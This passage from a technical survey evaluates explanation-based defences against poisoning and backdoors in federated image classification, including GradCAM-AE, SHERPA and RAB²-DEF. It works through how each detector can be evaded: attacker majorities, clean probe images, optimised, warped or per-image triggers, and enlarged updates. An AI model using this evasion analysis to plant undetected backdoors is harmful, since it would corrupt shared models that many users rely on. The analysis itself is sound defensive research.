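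| Network and dataset | GradCAM-AE: caught / false alarms | LayerCAM-Krum: caught / false alarms | LayerCAM-AE: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 100% / 0% | 51.7% / 6.9% | 100% / 0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 100% / 1.0% | 33.7% / 9.5% | 100% / 0% |
| RegNetY-800MF, SVHN | 84.8% / 0.4% | 54.7% / 6.5% | 100% / 0% |
| RegNetY-800MF, CIFAR-100 | 82.8% / 2.0% | 95.0% / 0.7% | 100% / 0% |

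LayerCAM-AE made no mistakes in these tests or in the four with IID data. The autoencoder clearly contributed, because the server got much worse results when it compared the same heat maps by distance. Changing from Grad-CAM to LayerCAM made a smaller difference, mostly on RegNetY-800MF. On IID data, GradCAM-AE also caught every malicious client and wrongly flagged at most 1.6% of the honest ones.

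In the IID results, GradCAM-AE's accuracy drops on CIFAR-100. The paper attributes this to GradCAM-AE failing to detect the malicious models in round 21, but the table shows a perfect detection rate for that run.

More uneven data affected GradCAM-AE more than LayerCAM-AE. With ResNet-18 and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, GradCAM-AE's detection rate fell and the global model was only 60% accurate, compared with 83% at 0.5 and 86% at 0.9. (These results fit the usual convention that a smaller parameter means more uneven data, although the paper says the opposite.) LayerCAM-AE's accuracy was nearly the same for all values from 0.1 to 0.9.

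*ViCAM-DFL* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, applies the method to a network with no server, in which every client checks its neighbours' models. It reports perfect detection with three malicious clients among 24 neighbours and, unlike the earlier papers, gives the coefficient, 1.5. However, its detection table repeats the LayerCAM-AE paper's figures for non-IID CIFAR-100 to the last digit, including those for the competing methods, so it does not provide independent support. It also assumes that the party checking the models has the same data as the honest clients, which makes honest heat maps easier to recognise than they would be in practice.

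### Why honest clients produced blank Grad-CAM maps

Zheng and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and LayerCAM maps directly for RegNetY-800MF on CIFAR-100, with the Dirichlet parameter at 0.1. In the sixth round, Grad-CAM produced blank maps for four honest clients (5, 11, 16 and 19), and the server misclassified them as attackers. LayerCAM produced usable maps for all four.

They attribute the improvement to LayerCAM's finer detail and its ability to combine several layers. The second reason can't apply, because both systems use only the last convolutional layer. The formulas suggest a simpler explanation. ResNet-50 and RegNetY-800MF average each of their final feature maps and compute a class score as a weighted sum of these averages. The gradient is therefore the same at every position in a final feature map, so Grad-CAM's averaging of it changes nothing. The only difference is that LayerCAM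 discards negative gradients before adding the maps together, while Grad-CAM keeps them, so they count against the class.

Suppose two feature maps are active at the same position. The first has value 4 and weight 0.5, and the second has value 6 and weight −0.5. Grad-CAM adds 2 and −3 and replaces the result, −1, with zero. LayerCAM drops the negative term and keeps the 2. If the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it at every position, Grad-CAM produces a blank map, while LayerCAM still shows the evidence for the class.

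A blank map would then accurately show that the model computes no net evidence for the class. One would expect this from an honest client's model when the class is missing from its training data, and many clients will lack the probe's class because there are 100 classes and the data is very uneven. LayerCAM seems to work better because it ignores this difference between honest clients, which has nothing to do with an attack. The same property could hide an attack that works mainly by adding evidence against the correct class.

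### More classes, more clients and running time

LayerCAM-AE made its first errors on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It caught 92.8% of the malicious clients and classified 98.8% of all clients correctly. The paper also reports a false positive rate of 0.238, which is inconsistent with that accuracy. At that rate, the server would wrongly flag five of 21 honest clients in an average round, and its accuracy could not exceed about 79%. The reported accuracy and detection rate imply a false positive rate of about 0.003, so 0.238 is probably a misprint.

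Zheng and colleagues point out that some honest clients may have no images of the probe's class, so their maps differ from those of the other honest clients. This could explain the errors. Using several probe images from different classes might help, because the server would then flag a client only if its maps looked unusual for most of them. On CelebA, a set of higher-resolution face photographs, detection was perfect again.

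When the number of clients rose from 24 to 100 on non-IID CIFAR-100, with three attackers in both cases, the global model's accuracy fell from 70% to 57.5%. The threshold itself should have worked better with more clients, since three identical attackers among 100 would lie 5.7 standard deviations above the mean. Zheng and colleagues explain that each client had less data, which made the honest models vary more and reduced the detection rate. Smaller local datasets can also lower accuracy without any attack, and the test does not separate the two effects.

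The defence takes little time compared with training. A round with LayerCAM-AE took 61.0 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 55.5 seconds for Multi-Krum and 61.4 for GradCAM-AE. In a separate measurement with 24 clients, the heat maps and autoencoder together took 1.6 seconds per round, and the heat maps alone took 0.8 seconds. The server needs only one image and one map per client, whereas MISA and SentiNet must run many altered images through a model for every input they check.

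### Would a clean probe reveal a backdoor?

Zheng and colleagues chose untargeted poisoning because it is so disruptive, though they acknowledge that it is generally easier to detect than a backdoor. They leave tests on backdoors to future work but expect GradCAM-AE to succeed. They reason that a client planting a backdoor trains its model toward a goal that honest clients do not share, which changes the model's activation patterns. Its heat map should therefore differ from the honest ones, and the autoencoder should reconstruct it poorly.

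The probe is a clean image, which makes backdoors hard to detect because the attacker trains a backdoored model to treat clean images normally. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes the attacker's aim as making the global model respond to the trigger while preserving its usefulness and suppressing any evidence that a defence might detect. Untargeted poisoning, by contrast, has to spoil the model's performance on ordinary images such as the probe. The LayerCAM-AE paper attributes its success to this, arguing that changes large enough to reduce test accuracy significantly also distort the heat maps. That argument does not cover attacks that leave accuracy intact.

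Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a weight, so a feature map that is zero everywhere adds nothing to the heat map, however large its weight. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their road-sign network that activate only when the trigger is present. These neurons would be inactive on a clean probe, so the heat map would leave out the part of the model that implements the backdoor. LayerCAM also multiplies by the feature maps, so it has the same limitation. Coduri provides a single example of this, a clean glioma scan for which a backdoored network's heat map looked normal.

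However, a model that labels an image normally may still produce an abnormal heat map. Two models can predict the same label from different features, and training on triggered images may alter the features that a model uses for clean ones. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* found attribution towards the target class even on clean images, so a heat map for that class might reveal more than one for the probe's true class.

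The server doesn't know the target class, so it would have to compute a map for every class and look for an unusual one. For CIFAR-100, this means 100 maps per client and 100 chances of a false alarm. The difference caused by a backdoor would also have to be large compared with the differences between honest clients. If honest clients' errors range from 0.005 to 0.009, a backdoored client with an error of 0.008 would not stand out. The detection rate was lower when the attacker modified only 20% of the weights, which suggests that small changes are harder to find even when they are meant to do visible damage.

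The closest experiment so far is in *FedCLEAN* (Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2025). The server runs 250 to 500 clean images through each client's model and uses an autoencoder to compare the activation maps, which show how strongly the features respond but not how much they contribute to a class score. The tests include backdoor attacks, but the attacks are poor examples of hidden backdoors. In one case, accuracy on clean images fell to 21.2% without a defence, so an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the attack. Two of the four backdoor attacks barely worked even without a defence.

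To settle the question, experimenters would need a backdoor that works on nearly all triggered images and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. They could then compare the reconstruction errors of the clients that planted it with those of honest clients in the round when the backdoor first enters the global model, before honest clients inherit it.

Even if the heat maps were identical, the updates could still contain evidence of an attack. *FedSurrogate* (2026) reports that malicious clients push certain layers towards linking the trigger to the target label, while honest clients do not. The server can measure this difference in the weights without running images through the models or activating the backdoor.

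## Experiments at the server: comparing feature attributions

GradCAM-AE compares one heat map per client, computed for a single probe image. Other defences compare attributions for every class or for thousands of test images. Most of them target label flipping, in which a malicious client trains on wrong labels but leaves its images unaltered, but RAB²-DEF was also tested on backdoors.

Manna, Kasyap and Tripathy presented an early example, MOAT, in 2021. The server computes SHAP scores for each client's model and converts them to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean. It treats clients whose z-scores pass a threshold as malicious. Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues object in *SHERPA* that a good threshold is hard to find in advance and varies with the dataset. Z-scores also have the limit derived for GradCAM-AE's threshold. If half the clients are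 identical attackers, their scores lie only one standard deviation from the mean, however extreme they are.

### SHERPA step by step

SHERPA (2024) replaces MOAT's threshold with clustering:

1. The server picks one or more sample images, for instance from the data it used to train the first global model. If it has no trustworthy data, it can use random values or a blank input.
2. It computes a SHAP map for every class with every client's model. Ten clients and ten classes give 100 maps per sample image.
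3. An algorithm called HDBSCAN groups similar maps into clusters.
4. The server checks which classes the maps in each cluster belong to. If they all belong to the same class, the cluster is normal. If they belong to different classes, the cluster is suspicious, and every map in it adds one point to its client's score.
5. The server leaves out the clients whose score exceeds the average score.

The server also reduces the influence of the remaining clients by multiplying each client's contribution by $1 - S/(|C|\,|d_s|)$, where $S$ is the client's score, $|C|$ is the number of classes and $|d_s|$ is the number of sample images.

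The printed algorithm removes clients whose score is equal to or above the average, but the text describes removing only those above it. The version in the text must be the intended rule. In a round with no suspicious clusters, all the scores and their average would be zero, so the printed algorithm would remove every client.

HDBSCAN looks for places where points are densely packed, and it does not need to know the number of clusters in advance. It measures the distance between two maps $a$ and $b$ as

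$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{\, d_{\text{core}}(a),\; d_{\text{core}}(b),\; d(a,b) \,\}$$

Here $d(a,b)$ is the ordinary distance, and $d_{\text{core}}$ is the distance from a map to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Suppose $k = 5$ and two maps are 2 units apart, but the fifth nearest neighbour of one of them is 6 units away. HDBSCAN then treats the two maps as at least 6 units apart. This helps separate a malicious map that lies near a few honest ones. HDBSCAN gives all isolated maps the same outlier label, and SHERPA treats them as one cluster. This cluster is usually suspicious because it mixes classes.

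### When most clients are malicious

Sandeepa and colleagues consider two attacks, random and targeted label poisoning. In random poisoning, the malicious client gives its images random labels. The client's model therefore learns no connection between the shape of a digit and its label. Its maps for all ten classes look much alike and fall into one cluster, while the honest clients' maps form ten clusters, one for each digit.

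SHERPA can recognise the malicious cluster from its mixed labels, without counting its clients. Suppose 16 of 20 clients poison their labels at random, and the server uses one sample image. Each malicious client has ten maps in the mixed cluster and a score of 10, while the honest clients score 0. The average is 8, so the server removes the 16 malicious clients and keeps the four honest ones, whereas a rule that trusted the largest group would have kept the malicious clients.

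The table shows the share of 20 clients that each defence classified correctly on MNIST.

| Malicious clients | SHERPA | MOAT | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 67% | 96% |
| 30% | 100% | 62% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% | 43% | 55% |
| 80% | 98% | 66% | 60% |

When 80% of clients were malicious, SHERPA caught all of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest ones, for an accuracy of 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 90% = 98%. Flagging every client would have been 80% accurate, which is better than both MOAT and Multi-Krum.

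SHERPA's other results are weaker. In a separate test with random poisoning by 10 of 20 clients, it was 95% accurate on MNIST and 93% accurate on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. On two datasets of network traffic, it was 87% and 85% accurate, and it wrongly flagged 24% of the honest clients on one and 16% on the other.

The traffic datasets have only two classes, so each sample gives the server fewer maps to cluster. More samples can make up for this. When SHERPA checked models that classify faces as male or female, its accuracy was 56% with one sample image and 94% with five. The extra samples add time because SHAP is slow. With MNIST, one round of checking took about 16 seconds for 20 clients.

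### Two swapped labels

In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses which labels to change. Sandeepa and colleagues give an example in which three of ten clients swap the labels 1 and 7. HDBSCAN produces eight normal clusters and two mixed ones. One can tell from the mixed clusters that the labels were swapped, but not which clients swapped them.

One mixed cluster contains the honest clients' maps for "1" and the attackers' maps for "7", because the attackers' models use the features of a 1 when they output "7". The other contains the honest clients' maps for "7" and the attackers' maps for "1". Under SHERPA's rule, every map in a mixed cluster adds a point, so all ten clients, honest and malicious, score 2, and none exceeds the average. With one sample image, the server multiplies every contribution by 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, which leaves the clients' relative influence unchanged.

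Real scores would vary more than this, but nothing in the rule would make the attackers' scores higher. The server could compare each map with the most common label in its cluster, but that would work only if most of the clients were honest. The paper specifies random poisoning for the tests on clothing and network traffic. It does not specify which attack produced the 98%, though perfect or nearly perfect results are much easier to explain for random poisoning.

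Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested SHERPA independently in *FedLAD*, comparing it with their own defence and four others on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of news articles. The ten clients had non-IID data (α = 0.5), and the malicious ones swapped two labels. There was no trigger, so attack success was how often the global model gave the malicious clients' examples their flipped labels. Attacks succeeded more often against SHERPA than against the other four existing defences. All five failed once more than half the clients were malicious.

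Xiong and colleagues suggest that SHAP's sampling misses important features, and argue that all five defences need an honest majority. The honest-majority argument may well apply to swapped labels, where the mixed clusters give honest and malicious clients the same score, but it does not describe how SHERPA handles random poisoning. The non-IID data may also have contributed, since honest clients' maps for the same class would have differed more. The test does not separate these causes.

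### Grad-CAM maps, one class at a time

*Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Using Explainable AI* (2025) combines Grad-CAM with DBSCAN, an older clustering algorithm in which the user sets how close together points must be to form a cluster. The method compares the clients' Grad-CAM maps separately for each class. This suits label flipping because a client that swaps two of ten labels may produce normal maps for the other eight, and averaging over all ten would hide most of the difference.

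Working on one class at a time should also avoid SHERPA's problem with swapped labels. Among the maps for "7", the honest ones show evidence for a 7 and the malicious ones for a 1, so they should form separate clusters. The server must then decide which cluster is honest, and choosing the larger one again requires an honest majority. The study used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Its abstract reports accurate detection even when malicious clients made up a "substantial portion" of the network, but gives no figure.

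### Why a clean image reveals label flipping more directly

Label flipping teaches a model to misclassify ordinary images, so it has to change how the model uses ordinary features. A backdoor adds a response to the trigger and is meant to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

A toy model shows the difference. It scores an image for the label "7" by adding up the weights of the features present. The three possible features are a vertical stroke, a bar at the top and a white patch in the corner. An ordinary 7 has the stroke and the bar, and the patch is the trigger.

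To compare two explanations, treat each as a list of numbers and compute their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. The table gives the contributions of the stroke, the bar and the patch, in that order, and compares each client's explanation with the honest one for the same image.

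| Client | Clean 7 | Similarity to honest | 7 with the patch | Similarity to honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 3, 0 | 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 1 |
| Label flipping (1 and 7 swapped) | 2, −3, 0 | −0.61 | 2, −3, 0 | −0.61 |
| Backdoor | 1, 3, 0 | 1 | 1, 3, 10 | 0.30 |

In the label-flipping client's model, the bar now counts as evidence against a 7, so the explanation is wrong even for a clean image. The backdoored client's model has a large weight on the patch, but it contributes nothing when the patch is absent.

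Features in a real network share weights, so training on triggered images may also change the attributions for clean ones. Experiments on label flipping cannot measure the size of this change, so they are only weak evidence that a defence would work against backdoors.

### RAB²-DEF: ranking clients by similarity

*RAB²-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024) compares explanations and tests this method on real backdoors, label flipping and clients that send random weights. The final version appeared in a journal in February 2026.

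RAB²-DEF uses local linear explanations, which, like LIME, fit a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one image. The server keeps a set of clean, labelled test images and proceeds as follows:

1. For each test image $v$ and client $i$, it computes an importance matrix $A_{i,v}$, which scores the parts of the image for the model's class probabilities.
2. It calculates the average cosine similarity between each client's matrix and those of the other clients, and adds up the results over all the test images. The total is $f_i$.
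3. It measures each client's distance from the client with the highest total, $X_i = \max_j f_j - f_i$. The most typical client has a distance of zero.
4. It ranks the clients and assigns their weights in the average. Outliers get a weight of zero, and the most typical clients get twice the weight of the rest.

For example, if 10 of 100 clients are in the most typical group and five are outliers, the server gives each of the ten a weight of 2/105 and each of the remaining 85 a weight of 1/105.

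### A cut-off at three times the mean distance

The cut-off for outliers comes from a rule often used for box plots. Take the third quartile, the value that a quarter of the data exceed, and add 1.5 times the interquartile range, the gap between the first and third quartiles. RAB²-DEF does not read the quartiles off the clients' actual distances. It assumes that the distances follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and larger ones increasingly rare:

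$$P(X > x) = e^{-\lambda x}$$

The rate $\lambda$ is 1 divided by the mean distance. Setting the probability to 1/4 gives the third quartile, $\ln 4/\lambda$, and setting it to 3/4 gives the first, $\ln(4/3)/\lambda$. The gap between them is $\ln 3/\lambda$, so the cut-off is

$$\frac{\ln 4 + 1.5 \ln 3}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.03}{\lambda}$$

In other words, the server discards every client whose distance is at least about 3.03 times the mean.

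If the exponential assumption held exactly and no client were malicious, about 4.8% of clients ($e^{-3.03}$) would still exceed the cut-off. With 100 clients, the server would discard about five honest ones in every round. This error rate is derived from the assumption, not measured.

Attackers raise the mean distance, and with it the cut-off. Suppose, as another idealisation, that all honest clients have a distance of zero and that a share $p$ of the clients are attackers with the same distance $d$. The mean is then $pd$ and the cut-off $3.03\,pd$. The attackers reach the cut-off only if

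$$d \ge 3.03\,pd, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \le \frac{1}{3.03} \approx 33\%$$

Above this share, the server removes none of them. As with GradCAM-AE, $d$ cancels out, so the result does not depend on how unusual the attackers' explanations are.

An example with 20 clients shows how abruptly this happens. The honest clients have a distance of 0.02 and the attackers 0.50.

| Attackers among 20 clients | Mean distance | Cut-off | Attackers removed |
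|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.134 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.164 | 0.498 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.188 | 0.570 | 0 |

The defense does worse when attackers form a majority with nearly identical explanations, because they then become the typical clients and the honest ones have the large distances. Once the honest share falls below about 33%, the server discards every honest client, by the same arithmetic. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe RAB²-DEF as able to adapt to a changing number of attackers, but it can do so only within these limits.

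### Results on backdoors

The backdoor experiments used three datasets. Fed-EMNIST consists of handwritten digits, with one client for each writer. Fashion-MNIST had 500 clients and CIFAR-10 had 100. The server had 8,000 test images for Fed-EMNIST and 2,000 for each of the other datasets. The trigger was a small black cross on Fed-EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST images and a white square of 5 by 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 images.

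The paper does not give the number of attackers. The server never removed more than five attackers in a round, and the average was often close to five, so there were probably five. If all the clients took part in each round, that would be 5% of the clients on CIFAR-10, far below the 33% limit.

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues compared RAB²-DEF with several defences that use no explanations. Median aggregation takes the median of the clients' values for each weight. Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit. The robust learning rate reverses the update to any weight when too few clients agree on its direction. DDaBA, an earlier defence by the same group, works much like RAB²-DEF but ranks clients by their models' accuracy on the server's test images.

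| Defence | Fed-EMNIST: clean accuracy / attack success | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 96.57% / – | 87.19% / – | 83.57% / – |
| None | 95.98% / 100% | 86.71% / 99% | 83.29% / 99% |
| Median | 92.35% / 1.58% | 83.78% / 2.03% | 81.97% / 1.74% |
| Norm clipping | 95.87% / 5.53% | 85.61% / 7.12% | 82.91% / 8.01% |
| Robust learning rate | 92.65% / 0.89% | 85.99% / 0.91% | 82.39% / 0.95% |
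| DDaBA | 96.03% / 27.39% | 85.99% / 31.35% | 83.52% / 28.93% |
| RAB²-DEF | 96.12% / 1.01% | 86.93% / 0.88% | 85.97% / 0.93% |

Two other baselines did no better. Trimmed mean, which drops extreme values before averaging, left the attack success rate at about 2%, and clipping combined with random noise left it at 7% to 9%.

RAB²-DEF eliminated the backdoor about as well as the robust learning rate did and was more accurate on clean images. Some of that advantage may come from giving typical clients double weight rather than from removing attackers. On CIFAR-10, the model was more accurate with RAB²-DEF under attack than with plain averaging and no attack. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues say the double weight likely explains similar gains in their tests on label flipping and random weights.

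### Honest clients with skewed data

The experiments also included honest clients with unusual data, which the paper calls poor clients. These are the clients a server is most likely to mistake for attackers. In an example with the digit 0, a poor client's explanation followed the digit's outline fairly closely, though less clearly than an ordinary client's. The explanations from clients that flipped labels or sent random weights were scattered over the image. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues also judged the backdoored client's explanation clearly different from those of the honest clients.

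The table shows the average number of clients that each defence discarded per round during the backdoor attack.

| Dataset | Attackers: DDaBA | Attackers: RAB²-DEF | Poor clients: DDaBA | Poor clients: RAB²-DEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-EMNIST | 3.83 | 4.65 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.52 | 4.35 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.39 | 4.18 | 1.72 | 0.31 |

RAB²-DEF caught more attackers and discarded far fewer poor clients. The paper's description of DDaBA's worst rounds suggests that there were also five poor clients. If so, RAB²-DEF discarded 4% to 6% of them per round. The paper does not report how many ordinary honest clients RAB²-DEF discarded or how skewed the poor clients' data were.

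During the random-weights attack, RAB²-DEF discarded almost no poor clients. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues consider this the easiest attack to recognise because the malicious updates are so unlike all the others. Extreme attackers also raise the mean distance, and with it the cut-off, which may have helped keep unusual honest clients from being discarded.

A discarded client can end up with a less accurate model. Under the paper's assumption that such a client has to use the model it trained alone, the poor clients' average accuracy on CIFAR-10 during the backdoor attack was 70.1% with DDaBA and 85.2% with RAB²-DEF.

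### Were these backdoors hidden?

The server used clean test images, so the objection to GradCAM-AE also applies to RAB²-DEF. Explanations of a backdoored model's predictions may look normal on clean images. RAB²-DEF's results are the best evidence so far that explanations on clean images can reveal a backdoored client. These explanations also contain more information than accuracy alone, because RAB²-DEF caught about 0.8 more attackers per round than DDaBA and attack success was about 1%, compared with about 30% for DDaBA.

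DDaBA's results, however, raise doubts about how well the attackers were hidden. DDaBA ranks clients only by their accuracy on clean images, so it should detect few attackers whose backdoors are well hidden. Yet it removed an average of 3.4 to 3.8 attackers per round, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 poor clients. Many of the attackers' models must therefore have been noticeably less accurate on clean images, even though the attack lowered the global model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

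Enlarged updates, as in model replacement, could explain the difference. Suppose there are 100 clients, and one weight is 0.30 in the global model and 0.32 in the backdoored one. The attacker multiplies its change by 100 and uploads 0.30 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.30. If the other 99 clients upload 0.30, the average is 0.32, and the new global model works normally. But the server computes its explanations and accuracy from the uploaded model, in which this weight is 2.30. A network with many such weights may fail on any image, with or without a trigger.

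The paper does not specify whether its attackers used model replacement. Norm clipping reduced attack success from at least 99% to 8% or less, which suggests that they did, because clipping affects only large updates. The removal counts fit this less well. If five attackers took part in every round, RAB²-DEF missed between 0.35 and 0.82 of them on average, and a single sufficiently enlarged update should have restored the backdoor. The misses may have come mainly in early rounds, leaving time for the backdoor to fade.

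Local linear explanations may also have an advantage over Grad-CAM because they run each model on altered copies of an image, and an alteration in the corner could resemble the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor. Grad-CAM uses only the original image, so it cannot activate the backdoor this way. Nobody has tested whether this difference contributed to RAB²-DEF's results. An experiment that tests this and rules out the effect of enlarged updates would need attackers that send normal-sized updates and upload models as accurate on clean images as the honest ones.

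## Evidence by type of attack: where localisation and client tests fail

The trigger in the RAB²-DEF experiments was a small black cross or a white square, and most other explanation-based detectors have been tested on similar triggers. Attackers can use many other kinds, some of which show up better on a heat map than others. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that defences based on saliency maps work only if the trigger is compact, large enough for the map to pick out, and the same in every image. It has to be the same because the defender confirms a suspicious region by checking its effect across images.

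### Compact patches, visible and faint

A compact patch meets both conditions, so the map for the attacker's label should have one bright spot on the patch. It usually does when the patch is visible, and Li and colleagues found that it can when the patch is faint. They put a 20 by 20 pixel square in the corner of 224 by 224 pixel photographs, once at full strength and once at about a tenth of full strength, and Grad-CAM highlighted the square in both cases.

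The paper calls the faint version a blended attack, a term that often refers to a pattern laid over the whole image. Here the square covered only 0.8% of the image. The result suggests that a trigger can be hard to see and still easy to locate, but it is not evidence about patterns that cover the whole image.

### Overlays, filters and warping

An overlay or a colour filter changes every pixel, so there is no small area for an attribution map to highlight. The map might be bright over most of the picture, or brightest on the object, as in a clean photograph. The clearest measurement comes from MISA, whose pixel scores missed almost all such triggers, while scores from inside the network revealed most of them. The attributions therefore contained evidence of the trigger, but it was not confined to one part of the image.

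Warping shifts pixels slightly, which bends contours without adding anything to the picture. A heat map shows which regions influence the model's prediction, but not whether the contours there have moved, so the map for a warped image of a dog will probably be bright on the dog. SentiNet would then cut out part of the dog and paste it into other images, where it would change few labels, and the warped image would pass as clean. Februus would repaint part of the dog and leave the rest of the warping in place.

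These are expectations based on how the detectors work. SentiNet and Februus both predate WaNet, a warping attack from 2021, so their original tests do not cover it. Abad and colleagues tested WaNet as one of five attacks, but they did not test either of these defences.

To test stored updates with a trigger that a client has caught, the server needs the client to send it. The client can send a patch on its own, but it would have to send the whole image if the trigger is a filter or a warp.

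### Triggers that differ from image to image

Li and colleagues introduced an attack that adds faint noise over the whole image, with different noise for every image. Its success rate was 99.5% on photographs from 200 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, and 100% on photographs of 100 celebrities. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Grad-CAM did not reveal the trigger.

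That last finding rests on example heat maps that the reader compares by eye. Li and colleagues conclude that their attack resists SentiNet, but they give no overlap scores and did not run the rest of the method. Unlike a patch, the noise covers the whole image and varies from one image to the next. MISA's pixel scores missed whole-image filters that were the same in every image, so the noise's coverage alone could explain the failure.

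In another of their experiments, noise made for one image and added to a different one activated the backdoor in 98.1% of the face photographs but only 23.3% of the ImageNet images. The noise was almost interchangeable on faces, so a paste test would work there if the defender could separate the noise from the photograph. However, the defender doesn't have the original photograph to compare with the triggered one. On ImageNet, even perfectly separated noise would fall well short of MISA's threshold of half the test images.

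A server could identify a malicious client even if the noise changed far fewer than half of the labels. Testing the noise on 100 ImageNet photographs should change about 23 labels with a backdoored model and almost none with a clean one. As before, the server would have difficulty obtaining the noise.

### Optimised triggers

An optimised trigger is a pattern that an algorithm has adjusted to work well on a particular model. Such a trigger can be as compact as a sticker, but *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* found that Grad-CAM heat maps often did not show it clearly.

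A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixels, here a frame around the image, that lets a fixed model perform a new task. In this study, the backdoor was in the prompt, not the model. The researchers ran SentiNet on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images for each of four models. They also ran STRIP, which uses no heat map. STRIP lays other pictures over the input and flags the input if the model's prediction hardly changes.

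| Model | SentiNet: fixed triggers missed | SentiNet: optimised triggers missed | STRIP: optimised triggers missed | Attack success of the optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 37.1% | 87.2% | 61.6% |
| BiT-M | 8.3% | 63.8% | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| ResNeXt (Instagram photographs) | 1.0% | 74.4% | 7.8% | 93.0% |
| CLIP | 35.2% | 99.7% | 3.3% | 99.9% |

SentiNet also flagged between 6.5% and 12.2% of clean images. On CLIP with the optimised trigger, it flagged 6.5% of clean images but only 0.3% of triggered ones, so a flagged image was less likely to contain the trigger than an unflagged one.

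The study attributes SentiNet's misses to Grad-CAM's failure to locate the trigger, and STRIP's results support this for three of the models. On these models, the trigger controlled the prediction firmly enough for STRIP to catch at least 92% of the images, so the heat map probably caused the misses. On ResNet-50, however, the trigger worked on only 61.6% of images. If the test included the other 38.4%, those alone could account for all of SentiNet's misses on that model.

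The fixed and optimised triggers also differed in size and position, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of optimisation. The fixed trigger was 2 by 2 pixels in the bottom right corner, and the optimised one was 4 by 4 pixels in the centre. The optimised trigger's larger size should have made it easier to find, but its position may have made it harder, as it did for MISA. Fixed triggers in the centre hardly worked on most of the models, but they did work on CLIP, so a test on CLIP could have separated the effect of position from that of optimisation.

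CLIP was difficult even with the fixed trigger. Whenever SentiNet missed a fixed trigger on any of the models, Grad-CAM had not located it accurately. The study's version of CLIP is a vision transformer, whereas the other three models are convolutional networks, which Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for. This difference may partly explain why CLIP was difficult, though the models also differ in their training data.

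These results weaken the case for a server comparing clients' Grad-CAM maps, even when the probe image contains the trigger, because a backdoored client's map may have no bright spot on an optimised trigger. The label the client's model gives the probe would be a more direct sign of a backdoor. This is an inference, since the study did not involve federated learning.

### Natural objects

When the trigger is an ordinary object, a heat map may well find it, but the defender still has to decide whether the model should rely on it. Februus almost completely succeeded in removing compact objects, such as a tattoo or a flag on a T-shirt, from face images. The racing stripes that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used as a trigger would probably be harder to remove, because a mask that covers the stripes also covers much of the car.

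In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested natural triggers in federated learning with eight clients, two of them malicious. In one task, the model classified hair colour, and the attack was meant to make it label anyone wearing sunglasses as having "black hair". In the other, a small blue cap above a stop sign made the model output a different traffic sign. The table shows the attack success rate under plain averaging and four defences.

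| Way of combining updates | Hair colour, ResNet-18 | Hair colour, VGG-16 | Road signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 81.3% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.5% | 83.6% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.5% | 94.5% | 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.8% | 80.2% | 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 87.8% | 78.1% | 90.0% |

The natural trigger only partly explains these results. When the malicious clients used the same sunglasses in a simpler attack, Multi-Krum held attack success to 52.1% on ResNet-18, compared with 84.5% here. FilterFL also reduced accuracy on clean road signs to about 73%, so its 90.0% result comes from a model too inaccurate for most users.

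None of these defences uses explanations, so any conclusion about heat maps is inference. Whether a bright spot on sunglasses looks suspicious depends on the task. Sunglasses are irrelevant to hair colour, so a person who saw the map would have reason to worry. In face recognition, the map should be bright around the eyes anyway. The blue cap is outside the sign and should stand out, but Herath and colleagues trained and tested it only on stop signs. A paste test that moves the cap to other signs might therefore change few labels.

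A natural trigger does give the server one advantage, which is that its own test images may already contain it. Suppose one face in 20 in the server's collection wears sunglasses. A single probe image would then have a 5% chance of activating the backdoor. A server that averages over many images, as in RAB²-DEF, would include some that activate it, but the average would dilute their effect. If the backdoored client's explanations have a similarity of 0.30 to the honest ones for faces with sunglasses and 1 for all others, the average is

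$$0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.965$$

An honest client with unusual data could easily score lower. Comparing clients on the images where they disagree most, rather than on the average, would make the difference much easier to see.

### Splitting a trigger or adding attackers

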